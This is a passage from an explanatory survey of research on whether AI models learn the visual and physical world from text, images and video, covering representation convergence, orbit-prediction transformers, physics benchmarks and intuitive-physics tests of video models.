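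The instruction improved the match only when the researchers used activations from after the model had started writing, and the match dropped when they removed the sensory words from what it wrote. Adding random visual words to the captions also reduced the match, so the details had to suit the scene. The model evidently had relevant knowledge that it didn't use until prompted. It's unclear how detailed that knowledge is, because a model can recognize that a caption is about food while knowing little about what the food looks like. In a more practical test, the model answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone. An instruction to imagine seeing the scene raised its accuracy only from 64.8 to 67.1 percent.

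*The Grounding Gap*, a May 2026 study by Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, offers the clearest comparison between what models know and what they use. It examines abstract words such as "art" and "justice", which people often explain through experiences. Someone asked about art might mention a colorful painting, a favorite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers asked 21 models to list four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, repeating an experiment psychologists had done with people. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and verbal association.

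All the models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. Chlapanis and colleagues also correlated how often people and models used each category for each noun. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. A second experiment with different words and categories gave nearly the same result.

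The models did much better when the researchers asked them to rate words on 14 scales such as color, emotion and morality. Larger models scored higher, and the best one reached 0.76, compared with about 0.87 between groups of people. The difference between the two tests wasn't due to the choice of words, because on the 93 words that both used, the models reached 78 percent of the human level for ratings and 32 percent for free lists.

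The gap in the free lists may be smaller than it looks. The human figure of 0.97 comes from comparing averages over many people, and a single person's answers would match that average less closely. But this doesn't explain why models from different companies resemble one another more than they resemble people. Part of the reason may be post-training, since pretrained models gave somewhat more human-like lists. An assistant that has learned to give informative answers may define "justice" where a person would remember being treated unfairly.

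Chlapanis and colleagues also examined internal features of two small Gemma 3 models from Google, similar to those researchers traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models rated sensory properties poorly, but some of their features followed the human ratings much more closely. For most scales, the best feature had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8, though choosing the best of many features inflates these figures somewhat. Still, a model's activations can contain more sensory information than its answers show, so poor ratings are weak evidence that a model lacks sensory knowledge.

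### Which texts prepare a model for images

If text contains useful information about the visible world, a model trained on more of the right text should learn to use images more easily. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this in more than 100 controlled experiments in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. They pretrained models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters on text alone. They then connected each model to a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers, and trained the combination on captioned images and questions about images. Because this second stage was normally the same for every model, differences in the final scores could show what each had gained from its text.

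In one set of experiments, researchers trained 16 models of the same size, each on a different kind of text. Models trained on code, mathematics, academic writing, or writing about art or food did best on tests of counting objects or judging where things are in space. The model trained on ordinary web pages did best at recognizing what is in an image and reading the words in it.

Han and colleagues conclude that text gives models two separate abilities, reasoning about images and perceiving what is in them, though their figures don't support a sharp division. Across 105 models, scores correlated at 0.37 between the two kinds of test that depend mostly on perception and at 0.33 between the two that depend mostly on reasoning. Correlations between perception tests and reasoning tests were weak or slightly negative.

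The reasoning component came from text about code, mathematics and science. Scores kept rising until such text made up about 75 percent of the training data. Text describing how things look also helped, but a small amount was enough. The model trained on the best mixture, about 60 percent reasoning text and 15 percent visual descriptions, averaged 32.7 percent on the image tests. The worst mixture in the same search scored 30.7, so the choice of text made only a modest difference. Han and colleagues used a single random seed, so it is unclear how much of that difference is due to chance.

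It is doubtful that the reasoning component is knowledge about the visible world. Han and colleagues classified fewer than 4 percent of the code samples as containing anything visual. Code may instead teach a model to work through problems in steps, which helps with both text and images. When the researchers raised the share of code reasoning from zero to 100 percent, the proportion of the model's explanations that another language model judged logically sound rose only from 4.5 to 9.5 percent.

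The perception component is closer to what people mean by knowing how things look. No specialized kind of text improved it consistently, and Han and colleagues suspect it comes from the variety of web pages. In a test with 1,861 images, the model trained on web pages had its largest advantage with small and medium-sized objects, perhaps because web pages mention many minor things. But perception also depended heavily on the later training with images. Its scores varied with the vision encoder, and they fell most when the researchers removed the training questions about perception.

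## Do models of text and models of images represent the world alike?

In 2022, Merullo and colleagues connected a pretrained vision model to a pretrained language model by training only a linear map between them. The combination could caption images and answer questions about them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites this as one of many signs that networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world alike. The paper proposes that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn more tasks, whether they train on text or images. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Images and texts are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that large networks recover the structure of the things that cast them.

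Huh and colleagues expect the representations in text and image models to converge, because fewer representations work when a model must do many tasks rather than a few, and because larger networks are more likely to find the best representation. They also argue mathematically that text and images lead to the same representation.

### Why text and images could lead to the same representation

The argument assumes a simplified world in which events happen one after another, and each event has exactly one image and one description. One network is trained to distinguish pairs of images from events close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Another network is trained to do the same with the descriptions.

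Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that two neighboring observations are $a$ and $b$, and let $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ be how common each is. The best possible network represents $a$ and $b$ by lists of numbers $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ that satisfy

$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $c$ is a constant. The fraction compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose light-green leaves and blossom each make up 10 percent of observations, and 5 percent of neighboring pairs are a light-green leaf followed by blossom. Chance would give 1 percent, so the fraction is 5. It is 5 for the images and also for the descriptions, because each image has its own description. The same holds for every other pair, so both networks learn the same table of similarities, though neither receives the other's data.

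Text and images yield fairly similar representations of color. When Huh and colleagues arranged colors by how often they occur near one another in photographs, the result roughly matched the arrangement of color words in language models. Both arrangements resemble the way people perceive colors.

### When one description fits many images

Suppose dark-green leaves also make up 10 percent of observations but rarely occur near blossom, in only 0.2 percent of pairs. Their fraction is 0.2. If people write "green leaf" for both shades, the text contains only one fraction for the two of them:

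$$\frac{0.05 + 0.002}{0.2 \times 0.1} = 2.6$$

A network trained on images can represent light-green leaves as close to blossom and dark-green leaves as far from it, but a network trained on these descriptions can't, however large it is.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only descriptions that correspond one-to-one with the world. Words can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker hypothesis, in which the amount of information that text and images share limits how closely their representations can agree. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions increased the agreement.

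Language and vision models also match more closely when each image has several captions. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) measured how well a linear map could predict a language model's activations from a vision model's, and the reverse. Averaging the language model's activations over more captions of the same image, up to about ten, improved the predictions. Most of the captions were paraphrases, which add little information about the image, so averaging probably helped mainly by canceling out differences in wording.

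He and colleagues also changed the images and captions to find out what the agreement depends on. Removing objects from the images or scrambling the words of the captions made the predictions worse, but turning the images gray made almost no difference. The models therefore seem to share mostly information about which things are in a scene and how they relate, and very little about color.

### Counting shared neighbors

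To compare real models, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. For each item $i$, they found the $k$ images whose activations were most similar to those of its image, and the $k$ captions whose activations were most similar to those of its caption. If $N_k^{\text{image}}(i)$ and $N_k^{\text{text}}(i)$ are these two sets of neighbors, the item's mutual nearest-neighbor score is

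$$s_i = \frac{\left|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)\right|}{k}$$

Suppose $k$ is 10 and one item is a photograph of a lighthouse with its caption. If 3 of the photograph's 10 nearest images have captions among the 10 nearest to its own caption, the item scores 0.3. The score for a pair of models is the average over all items. Identical representations score 1, and unrelated ones score about $k/n$ for $n$ items, which is 0.01 for 1,000 items.

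Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision models, but the highest similarity score was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between that and a perfect score is noise or a real difference.

Part of such a score can also be an artifact. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the best score, so models with more layers have more chances of a high one. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by assigning the captions to the images at random and checking how high the best score got. After the correction, scores based on the similarities among all items mostly stopped rising with model size, but neighbor scores still rose.

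Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge only on local neighborhoods. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues dispute this. They connected all the items in each representation with the shortest possible network of links, and found that more capable models agreed more on which items are linked. When they also required the links to have similar lengths, both the agreement and the advantage of larger models weakened. This suggests that the models agree more about which things are similar than about how similar they are.

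### From a thousand images to 15 million

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenLLaMA, a language model, and DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, still agree on nearest neighbors in very large collections. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbor of a car may be some other vehicle because the collection contains nothing closer. In a collection of millions, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model may find a caption about the same make of car.

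With ten neighbors, the score fell from 0.135 for 1,024 items to 0.008 for 15 million, or about one shared neighbor for every 12 items. The lower score is still far above chance. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collection grew, so its size alone doesn't explain the drop. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because two language models process exactly the same words, while a photograph and its caption each contain details that the other lacks.

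When Koepke and colleagues instead set the number of neighbors to one percent of the collection, the score stayed about the same as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore agree on broad groupings, such as vehicles or birds, but much less on which two vehicles are most alike. The original test couldn't show this difference because its ten neighbors were already about one percent of its 1,024 items.

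Researchers also tested whether stronger language models still agree more with vision models. Among 55 models, the newer ones no longer followed this earlier trend when strength was measured by four tests of knowledge and reasoning. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to next-token prediction. In a collection of a million items, the trend disappeared when the comparison used each item's ten nearest neighbors, but returned when it used the nearest one percent of items.

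Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Agreement between text and vision models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. It was then 83 to 92 percent as high as the agreement between vision models on a measure dominated by the broadest differences among the images, but only 51 to 58 percent as high on a measure that compares the whole ordering of similarities.

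But in the ImageNet results, agreement on the ordering was similar within and between categories. For images of the same category, it reached 77 to 85 percent of the level for vision models, and for the averages of whole categories, about 84 percent. The clearest evidence that fine structure differs is therefore the drop in the larger collections.

### Better captions and better training pairs

The disappearing trend may partly reflect the quality of the captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst et al., 2026) compared 21 language models using three sets of captions. With detailed descriptions written by people, the correlation between a model's score on a broad knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66. It was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.26 with short machine-written ones. Cutting the detailed descriptions to a tenth of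 their length still left a correlation of 0.59, so length wasn't the main reason for the difference.

Some of the difference between these correlations may be due to chance, because there were so few models. Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbors among 1,024 items, so their result shows that the trend continues for broad structure but does not show that it extends to fine detail. The best scores between a vision model and a language model were just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same kind.

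Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved a version of the hypothesis for joint-embedding models. Such a model trains on pairs of inputs and learns to give both members of a pair similar embeddings. Another part of its training objective prevents it from giving every input the same embedding. Let $z$ be a state of the world, $g_m(z)$ its image or text, and $f_m$ the network trained on that kind of data. The theorem states that

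$$f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m\,h(z)$$

where $h$ is the same for images and text, and $Q_m$ is a rotation, which turns the whole space without changing any distance or angle.

The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The world has finitely many states, and each image or text determines which state it came from.
- The training pairs connect the same states equally often in both kinds of data.
- Training finds the best possible solution, and all best solutions are rotations of one another.

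Under these conditions, the two networks solve the same problem with different labels for the states. An extension allows a state to have several captions, but each caption must still identify exactly one state. The caption "green leaf" doesn't meet this condition if the shade is part of the state.

Balestriero and LeCun use the second condition to explain why language models agree with vision models only partly. Next-token prediction in effect pairs the beginning of a text with its continuation. The two share an author's style as well as a subject, so the network also learns to represent style, which the matching image doesn't contain. They therefore trained a text network on pairs of texts about the same image. This network reached a neighbor score of 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, while a network of the same size trained on next-token prediction needed 900 million to reach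 0.111. With more training, their small network averaged 0.168 over four runs, compared with 0.154 for a language model over 600 times larger.

These experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and the text network had help from images. Pairing the texts requires knowing which ones describe the same image, and a captioning model that processes images wrote two of the three texts for each image. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced these captions with paraphrases made from text alone, the score in a smaller experiment fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The results show that the choice of training pairs matters a great deal, but not that a network can learn as much about images from ordinary text.

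### Differences that come from the data

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that larger models won't remove all of the disagreement. Two photographs of small birds on branches can look very different but have nearly identical captions. In one such pair, the similarity was 0.97 for the captions and −0.06 for the photographs, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Two street scenes showed the reverse, with a similarity of 0.44 for the captions and 0.96 for the photographs.

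Gideoni and colleagues also tested analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". If a linear map connects two representations exactly, every analogy that holds in one must hold in the other. For each analogy, they computed where the fourth item should be and checked whether the correct item was among the ten nearest to that point. Text models succeeded more than 75 percent of the time and vision models less than 45 percent, perhaps because photographs don't usually show facts such as London being a capital.

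This is good evidence against exact convergence, but some of the measured difference comes from the models rather than the data. On average, similarities differed 3.3 times as much between a vision model and a text model as between two closely related text models. They differed 11.2 times as much between one of those text models and the text half of CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions. Exact similarities therefore also depend on how a model was trained. Gideoni and colleagues accept that weaker versions of the hypothesis, which claim only partial agreement, are probably true.

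To test how useful this partial agreement is, they joined an image classifier to a language model and trained the combined model on captioned images, leaving out every example of certain concepts that each had already learned separately. The combined model named these concepts in 21.5 percent of test images, compared with 87.3 percent when the examples were included. The agreement was often enough to get close to the right concept but not to identify it. For example, the model described a pizza as a "large, round pie with a crust" and mistook an umbrella for a kite.

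### Agreement up to a rotation

Two models can also agree in how their activations affect their outputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) computes, for each word, the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to output that word. It then uses some words to find a rotation from one model's directions to another's, and tests the rotation on other words.

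Researchers took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in the text-trained Llama 3.1, rotated it, and added it to the activations of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images. Qwen3-VL then output "elephant" for a photograph of a dog. When they applied this kind of edit to only one half of a picture with two copies of an object, the model identified the new object in that half alone in 92 percent of tests.

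Qwen3-VL was trained on images together with text, so this doesn't show that the two kinds of data independently lead to the same structure. A better test used 19 image classifiers that had never been trained on text. Rotated directions from language models raised the score of the intended class in all 19, but had only 23 percent of the effect of the classifiers' own directions. For transfer from classifiers to language models, the figure was 20 percent. About two thirds of the effect also applied to closely related classes.

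People chose the classes, so the classifiers had learned human categories even without text. Vision models trained without class labels, including DINOv2, showed no clear agreement of this kind. The shared directions may therefore come partly from the categories people use, not only from the structure of the visible world.

### What text could teach about the visual world

If text and images lead to similar structures, a text-trained model needs few examples to connect its words to images. In Balestriero and LeCun's idealized setting, it needs no more captioned images than the embedding has dimensions.

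Text and image models can sometimes be matched without captioned images. Balestriero and LeCun used a method by Schnaus and colleagues that takes a set of images and a set of captions of other images, and looks for the rotation that best aligns the models' representations of them. With the language model Qwen3-8B and the image model DINOv2, this alignment sorted new images into ten categories with 83 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The images and captions came from the same collection, which makes matching easier. Still, the result counts against the strongest reading of Bender and Koller's octopus argument, because given enough photographs of the islands, the octopus might work out which ones show coconuts without anyone telling it.

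The photographs would supply the appearance of coconuts, and the text would supply only the relations that help match names to things, so a successful match wouldn't show that the octopus had known what coconuts look like. The neighbor scores have a similar limit. The captions come from people or models with access to the image, so a high score shows that a language model organizes reported details much as a vision model organizes images. It doesn't show that the language model could supply details that nobody reported, such as the shade of a leaf.

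Shared structure also doesn't settle what the representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that measures of similarity can't solve the disjunction problem, since two models' representations could match perfectly while both models respond to "dog or fox at dusk" rather than just "dog". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings of different kinds of data share structure, but rejects the Platonic interpretation. Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument defines reality as a series of events. A series of events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it.

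Some of the agreement between text and image models may arise because people choose both what to write about and what to photograph. Weddings, for example, are common in both text and photographs, while ordinary afternoons are rare. Two networks could agree closely because their data reflect the same choices, and their agreement wouldn't reveal what those choices leave out.

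## Do models learn physical laws from recorded data?

Comparing representations shows which things two models treat as similar, but not whether either model can predict what happens next. Physical laws let us predict how objects move. Planetary motion is a good test of whether a model has learned such a law, because physicists already know it and a short program can generate millions of orbits to train a network.

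### Two ways to predict an orbit

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. One can predict where a planet will go by fitting an ellipse to its past positions and continuing along the curve. Three exact positions determine the ellipse, and more help average out errors.

Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls the planet and the sun toward each other:

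$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. With this law, a prediction needs only the planet's present position and velocity, and two recent positions supply both. If $x_t$ is the position at step $t$, measured from the sun, and $\Delta t$ is the short time between steps, then

$$x_{t+1} \approx (2x_t - x_{t-1}) + a_t\,\Delta t^2, \qquad a_t = -GM\,\frac{x_t}{\lVert x_t \rVert^3}$$

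The part in parentheses is where the planet would be if it kept moving in a straight line. The acceleration $a_t$ is the force divided by the planet's mass, and $M$ is the mass of the sun. Suppose $GM$ is 1, $\Delta t$ is 0.1, and a planet has moved from (0.995, −0.100) to (1, 0). It would continue in a straight line to (1.005, 0.100), but the sun's pull shifts it by (−0.010, 0), so it arrives at (0.995, 0.100), which is on the same circle as the first two points.

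Newton's law and a fitted ellipse can both predict an undisturbed orbit. If another star passed by, the fitted ellipse would be wrong, while the Newtonian calculation would only need a second force. Newton's law also applies to falling apples. But a network that predicts undisturbed orbits well could be using either method, just as the taxi networks could predict legal turns without a coherent map.

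### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens. Each system had one to ten planets. The training data listed the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals of either a week or six months. Each coordinate was a token for one of 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometers wide.

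On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Planets move so little between observations that repeating the last position also gives a very small error, so this R² is less impressive than it looks. The network's mean squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

To find out whether the network had learned anything like Newton's mechanics, the researchers looked at its inductive bias, the way it tends to extend a few examples to new cases. Their test, the inductive bias probe, is easiest to follow with a simpler network that they trained on the moves of a walker on a line with five positions. The state is the walker's position, and each training sequence is a list of steps to the left, steps to the right and pauses. The test then goes as follows:

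1. Assign each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences, each with the label of the walker's final position.
3. Use the copy to predict labels for other sequences.
4. Repeat this 100 times with new random labels, starting from the original network each time.
5. Check how often two sequences get the same prediction when they end at the same position, and when they end at different ones.

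If $\hat{m}_D(x)$ is the prediction for sequence $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the true state, the two measures are

$$P\big[\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big] \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - P\big[\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big]$$

The researchers rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although it always predicted legal moves. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

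For orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels are simple functions of these numbers. Vafa and colleagues compared the fine-tuned copies with an oracle, a model given the true state directly. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

One objection is that no network could recover the planets' masses, which are part of the state, because the positions contain almost no information about them. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. The researchers also ran an easier version in which fine-tuning included two labeled points from every test orbit. The network could use these points to work out constants such as mass, but it still did poorly.

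### Five wrong laws of gravity

The force on a planet is a more direct test. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 1 percent of the true force vectors in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. Finally, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five random samples of the predictions. It returned five different formulas, including

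$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

None of the recovered laws resembled Newton's. When the researchers applied the same procedure to the oracle's predictions, they recovered the correct law all five times, so the task was feasible.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and the same kind of solar system. The formulas may differ only because no short formula fits the predictions. If so, they reveal little about how the network makes its predictions.

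Pretraining on Othello helped a transformer learn a new task without improving its scores on the inductive bias probe. The first score stayed at about 0.70 and the second fell from 0.84 to 0.62, which alone would suggest that the transformer had learned nothing useful about the board. But after further training to judge which color has more discs, it was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a transformer without pretraining. Part of the explanation is that Othello networks tend to group boards by their legal next moves. A network can therefore carry over a good deal of knowledge about the board even if it doesn't naturally group its inputs by the exact board.

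### What changed when the training changed

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how the network received its data. They built three general assumptions into the training, none of them about gravity.

The first is that nearby places are similar. Before training, the token for one bin is no more closely related to the token for the next bin than to any other, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbors. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the token representations of the network that Vafa's group had trained, and got an R² of 0.86 for each coordinate. This corresponds to a typical error of about 11 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, which is more than Saturn's distance from the sun. The network's predictions were accurate, so it must represent positions more precisely in some other form, but it had no simple map from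 which to compute distances. In a one-dimensional test, ten times as many bins required about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks the coordinates as plain numbers.

This created a second problem. When a network predicts many steps ahead, each prediction becomes input for the next, so small errors grow. Networks that used plain numbers often predicted that the planet would crash into the sun or fly off to infinity. The second assumption is that predictions should tolerate small errors. The researchers enforced it by adding random noise to past positions during training. With the right amount of noise, networks that used plain numbers predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens, whatever the amount of training data.

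These two changes produced a good predictor, but it worked like Kepler. A linear probe could decode the size and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with only about 0.9. The third assumption is that the future depends on the recent past. When the network could use only the last two positions instead of the last 100, the results reversed:

| Positions the network could use | Decoding the force (R²) | Decoding the ellipse (R²) |
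|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

A transformer trained on prediction can compute forces, but the training doesn't favor forces when another method works as well or better. Learning ellipses was the better solution here. The networks given long histories predicted more accurately than those given two positions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise.

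The third assumption also supplies much of what physicists had to discover. A network that sees only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long history, so the obvious remaining method is to compute the acceleration. The data used by Liu and colleagues also made this easier, because the sun's mass was always the same and a planet's position therefore determined its acceleration. In the earlier study the sun's mass varied tenfold, so two positions wouldn't have been enough to determine how strongly it pulled. Because the force results come only from probes, it is unclear whether the network would use the force in a new task.

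### Physics learned from text

Language models don't have to discover Newton's law of gravitation, because people have written it down many times, but they can fail to apply it to unfamiliar data. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a list of 450 planetary positions, with the strength of the force for ten of them, and asked for the missing values. They told the models that a planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the values were forces. The predictions were mostly poor.

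Pulley problems test whether a model can work out how the parts of a machine act on one another. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLMs have "mental" models*, described pulley systems to language models using code for a drawing program. The models picked a working system over one with randomly scattered parts 84 percent of the time, but their explanations treated both systems as connected. In one case, GPT-4's explanation for its correct choice was that the working system had more pulleys, although both had three.

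A longer version of the study, *LLM world models are mental* (2025), makes the 84 percent look less impressive. Robertson and Wolff added a test in which the broken systems looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. Accuracy fell to 51 percent, and guessing would give 50. In the first test, the models had probably noticed that the broken systems were jumbled, without tracing the force through the ropes. When asked for the exact mechanical advantage, they were right only 23 to 26 percent of the time, and their estimates mostly followed the number of pulleys.

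Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far better at physics problems in text. The current models had seemed to do badly on several hard tests until Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check the answers marked wrong. On three tests made from existing exercises, 148 of the 152 cases they checked were due to mistakes in the questions, the reference answers or the grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was written as $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is equal to it.

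The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on three tests written by experts, before and after the corrections.

| Test | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| CritPt (research-level problems) | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

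The corrected scores are somewhat inflated, because the physicists also removed questions they couldn't repair. This mattered little on CritPt, where GPT-5.6-Sol had already scored 82.6 percent on the 56 problems they examined, before any repairs.

Solving such problems requires knowing the laws and reasoning from them, and a model could learn both from textbooks. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) therefore used invented worlds with different laws, such as one in which force equals mass times velocity. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to infer the laws and make predictions from them. In the most complicated world, they predicted the direction of a change better than its size. Each model had only five trials in each world, so these results describe only a few cases.

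Models also do worse when they have to gather the evidence themselves. In *PhysMent* (2026), seven language models ran experiments in a physics simulator to answer questions about 105 scenes, and their accuracy ranged from 25 to 67 percent. Most failures came from answering too early or exploring inefficiently, and few from misunderstanding the physics.

### Swinging lamps

Video shows the motion that text only describes, so a model trained on video might learn physical laws more directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, tested this with six video generators. They fine-tuned each one on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They trained the models only to match the videos, without using equations of motion. A mechanical simulation supplied the correct answers.

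The researchers looked for three effects, each harder to detect than the one before. A lamp swings most when the shaking matches its natural rhythm. It rises as it swings out, because the rod keeps it on a circle. And wide swings take slightly longer than narrow ones:

$$T(\theta_0) = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \cdots\right)$$

where $T_n$ is the time for a very small swing and $\theta_0$ the largest angle, in radians. Going from 10 to 60 degrees lengthens the swing by only 7.1 percent, and this effect accounted for less than 1 percent of the squared displacement in the training videos. All six models reproduced the first effect and five reproduced all three.

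The best model here, Wan, extrapolated, whereas earlier work had found that video models imitate the closest training example in unfamiliar cases. The training lamps had effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 meters, and the test included lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 meters. The swings Wan generated matched those two lengths with a median error of at most 6.3 percent, while the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17 percent away.

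Some apparent failures to learn a law were failures to work out the starting conditions. When Hunyuan, another of the models, started from a single picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, it generated a video in which the lamp stayed frozen in the air. When it started from two seconds of video ending in the same position, the lamp swung correctly. A single picture shows the lamp's position but not its velocity, and the model apparently didn't infer that the lamp was at rest and about to fall.

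The results don't show that ordinary video is enough, because none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases before fine-tuning. But their earlier training did help. Two models that Li and colleagues trained only on the lamp videos fit familiar cases more closely than Wan, but merged the lamps into one when a scene contained three. The method also worked less well for sudden events. In videos of a block rocking on the floor, the block lost at most about a third of the speed it should have lost at each impact.

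In tests of general-purpose video generators, realistic-looking video often breaks physical laws. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) measured the motion that eight models generated in 40 controlled tasks, checking, for instance, whether the distance an object falls grows with the square of the time. Smooth, coherent video often failed these checks, and performance varied widely between tasks.

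### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them possible and impossible events, such as a ball stopping at a wall and a ball passing through it. Infants tend to look longer at the impossible event. Researchers test video models in a similar way, by checking whether their prediction error is larger for the impossible video.

V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, does well on an older test of this kind. It learns by predicting an internal representation of hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) describes intuitive physics as emerging in such models and pixel generators as staying close to chance. The contrast is less clear for some kinds of generator. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, cite scores of 87.2 percent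 for V-JEPA 2 and 85.4 percent for Cosmos, which predicts video tokens one after another.

A large prediction error doesn't show what caused it. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that most tests add up the error over large parts of the picture, so the error may come from something unrelated to the violation of physics. On a newer and harder set of videos, *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) found that a linear probe on V-JEPA 2's activations could tell possible from impossible events with only about 58 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A probe for the scene's appearance was about 98 percent accurate.

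Xie and Alanwar tested more directly whether V-JEPA 2 keeps track of an object it can't see. They hid the strip of the picture where a ball was moving, had the model predict the hidden part, and checked whether the prediction was closer to a video in which the ball was still there or to one in which it had vanished. Just after the ball disappeared, one version of the model predicted that it was still there in 92 percent of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, it did so in none. A faint trace of the ball remained, and the same version kept it for about a second when the researchers also hid most of the rest of the picture, as in its original training.

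For 3.5 seconds after a box closed over the ball, a probe could decode the box's contents from the part of the model that processes the visible video. But after half a second, the model's predicted representation contained the ball in only 2 percent of scenes. After brief extra training on simulated boxes, the model predicted that the ball was still in the box 100 percent of the time, up from 5 percent. This training also raised the score on the older surprise test from 84.2 to 93.3 percent, but extra training without any boxes raised that score too. A high score on that test is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned that hidden objects continue to exist.

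### What happens while the camera looks away

Anything outside the frame of a generated video is equivalent to a hidden object. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 9,600 videos from 23 generators. In one scene, a cat on the floor is supposed to jump onto a bed while the camera turns away and comes back. The cat should then be on the bed, but the models typically showed it still on the floor. In other cases, the cat had vanished or there were two cats.

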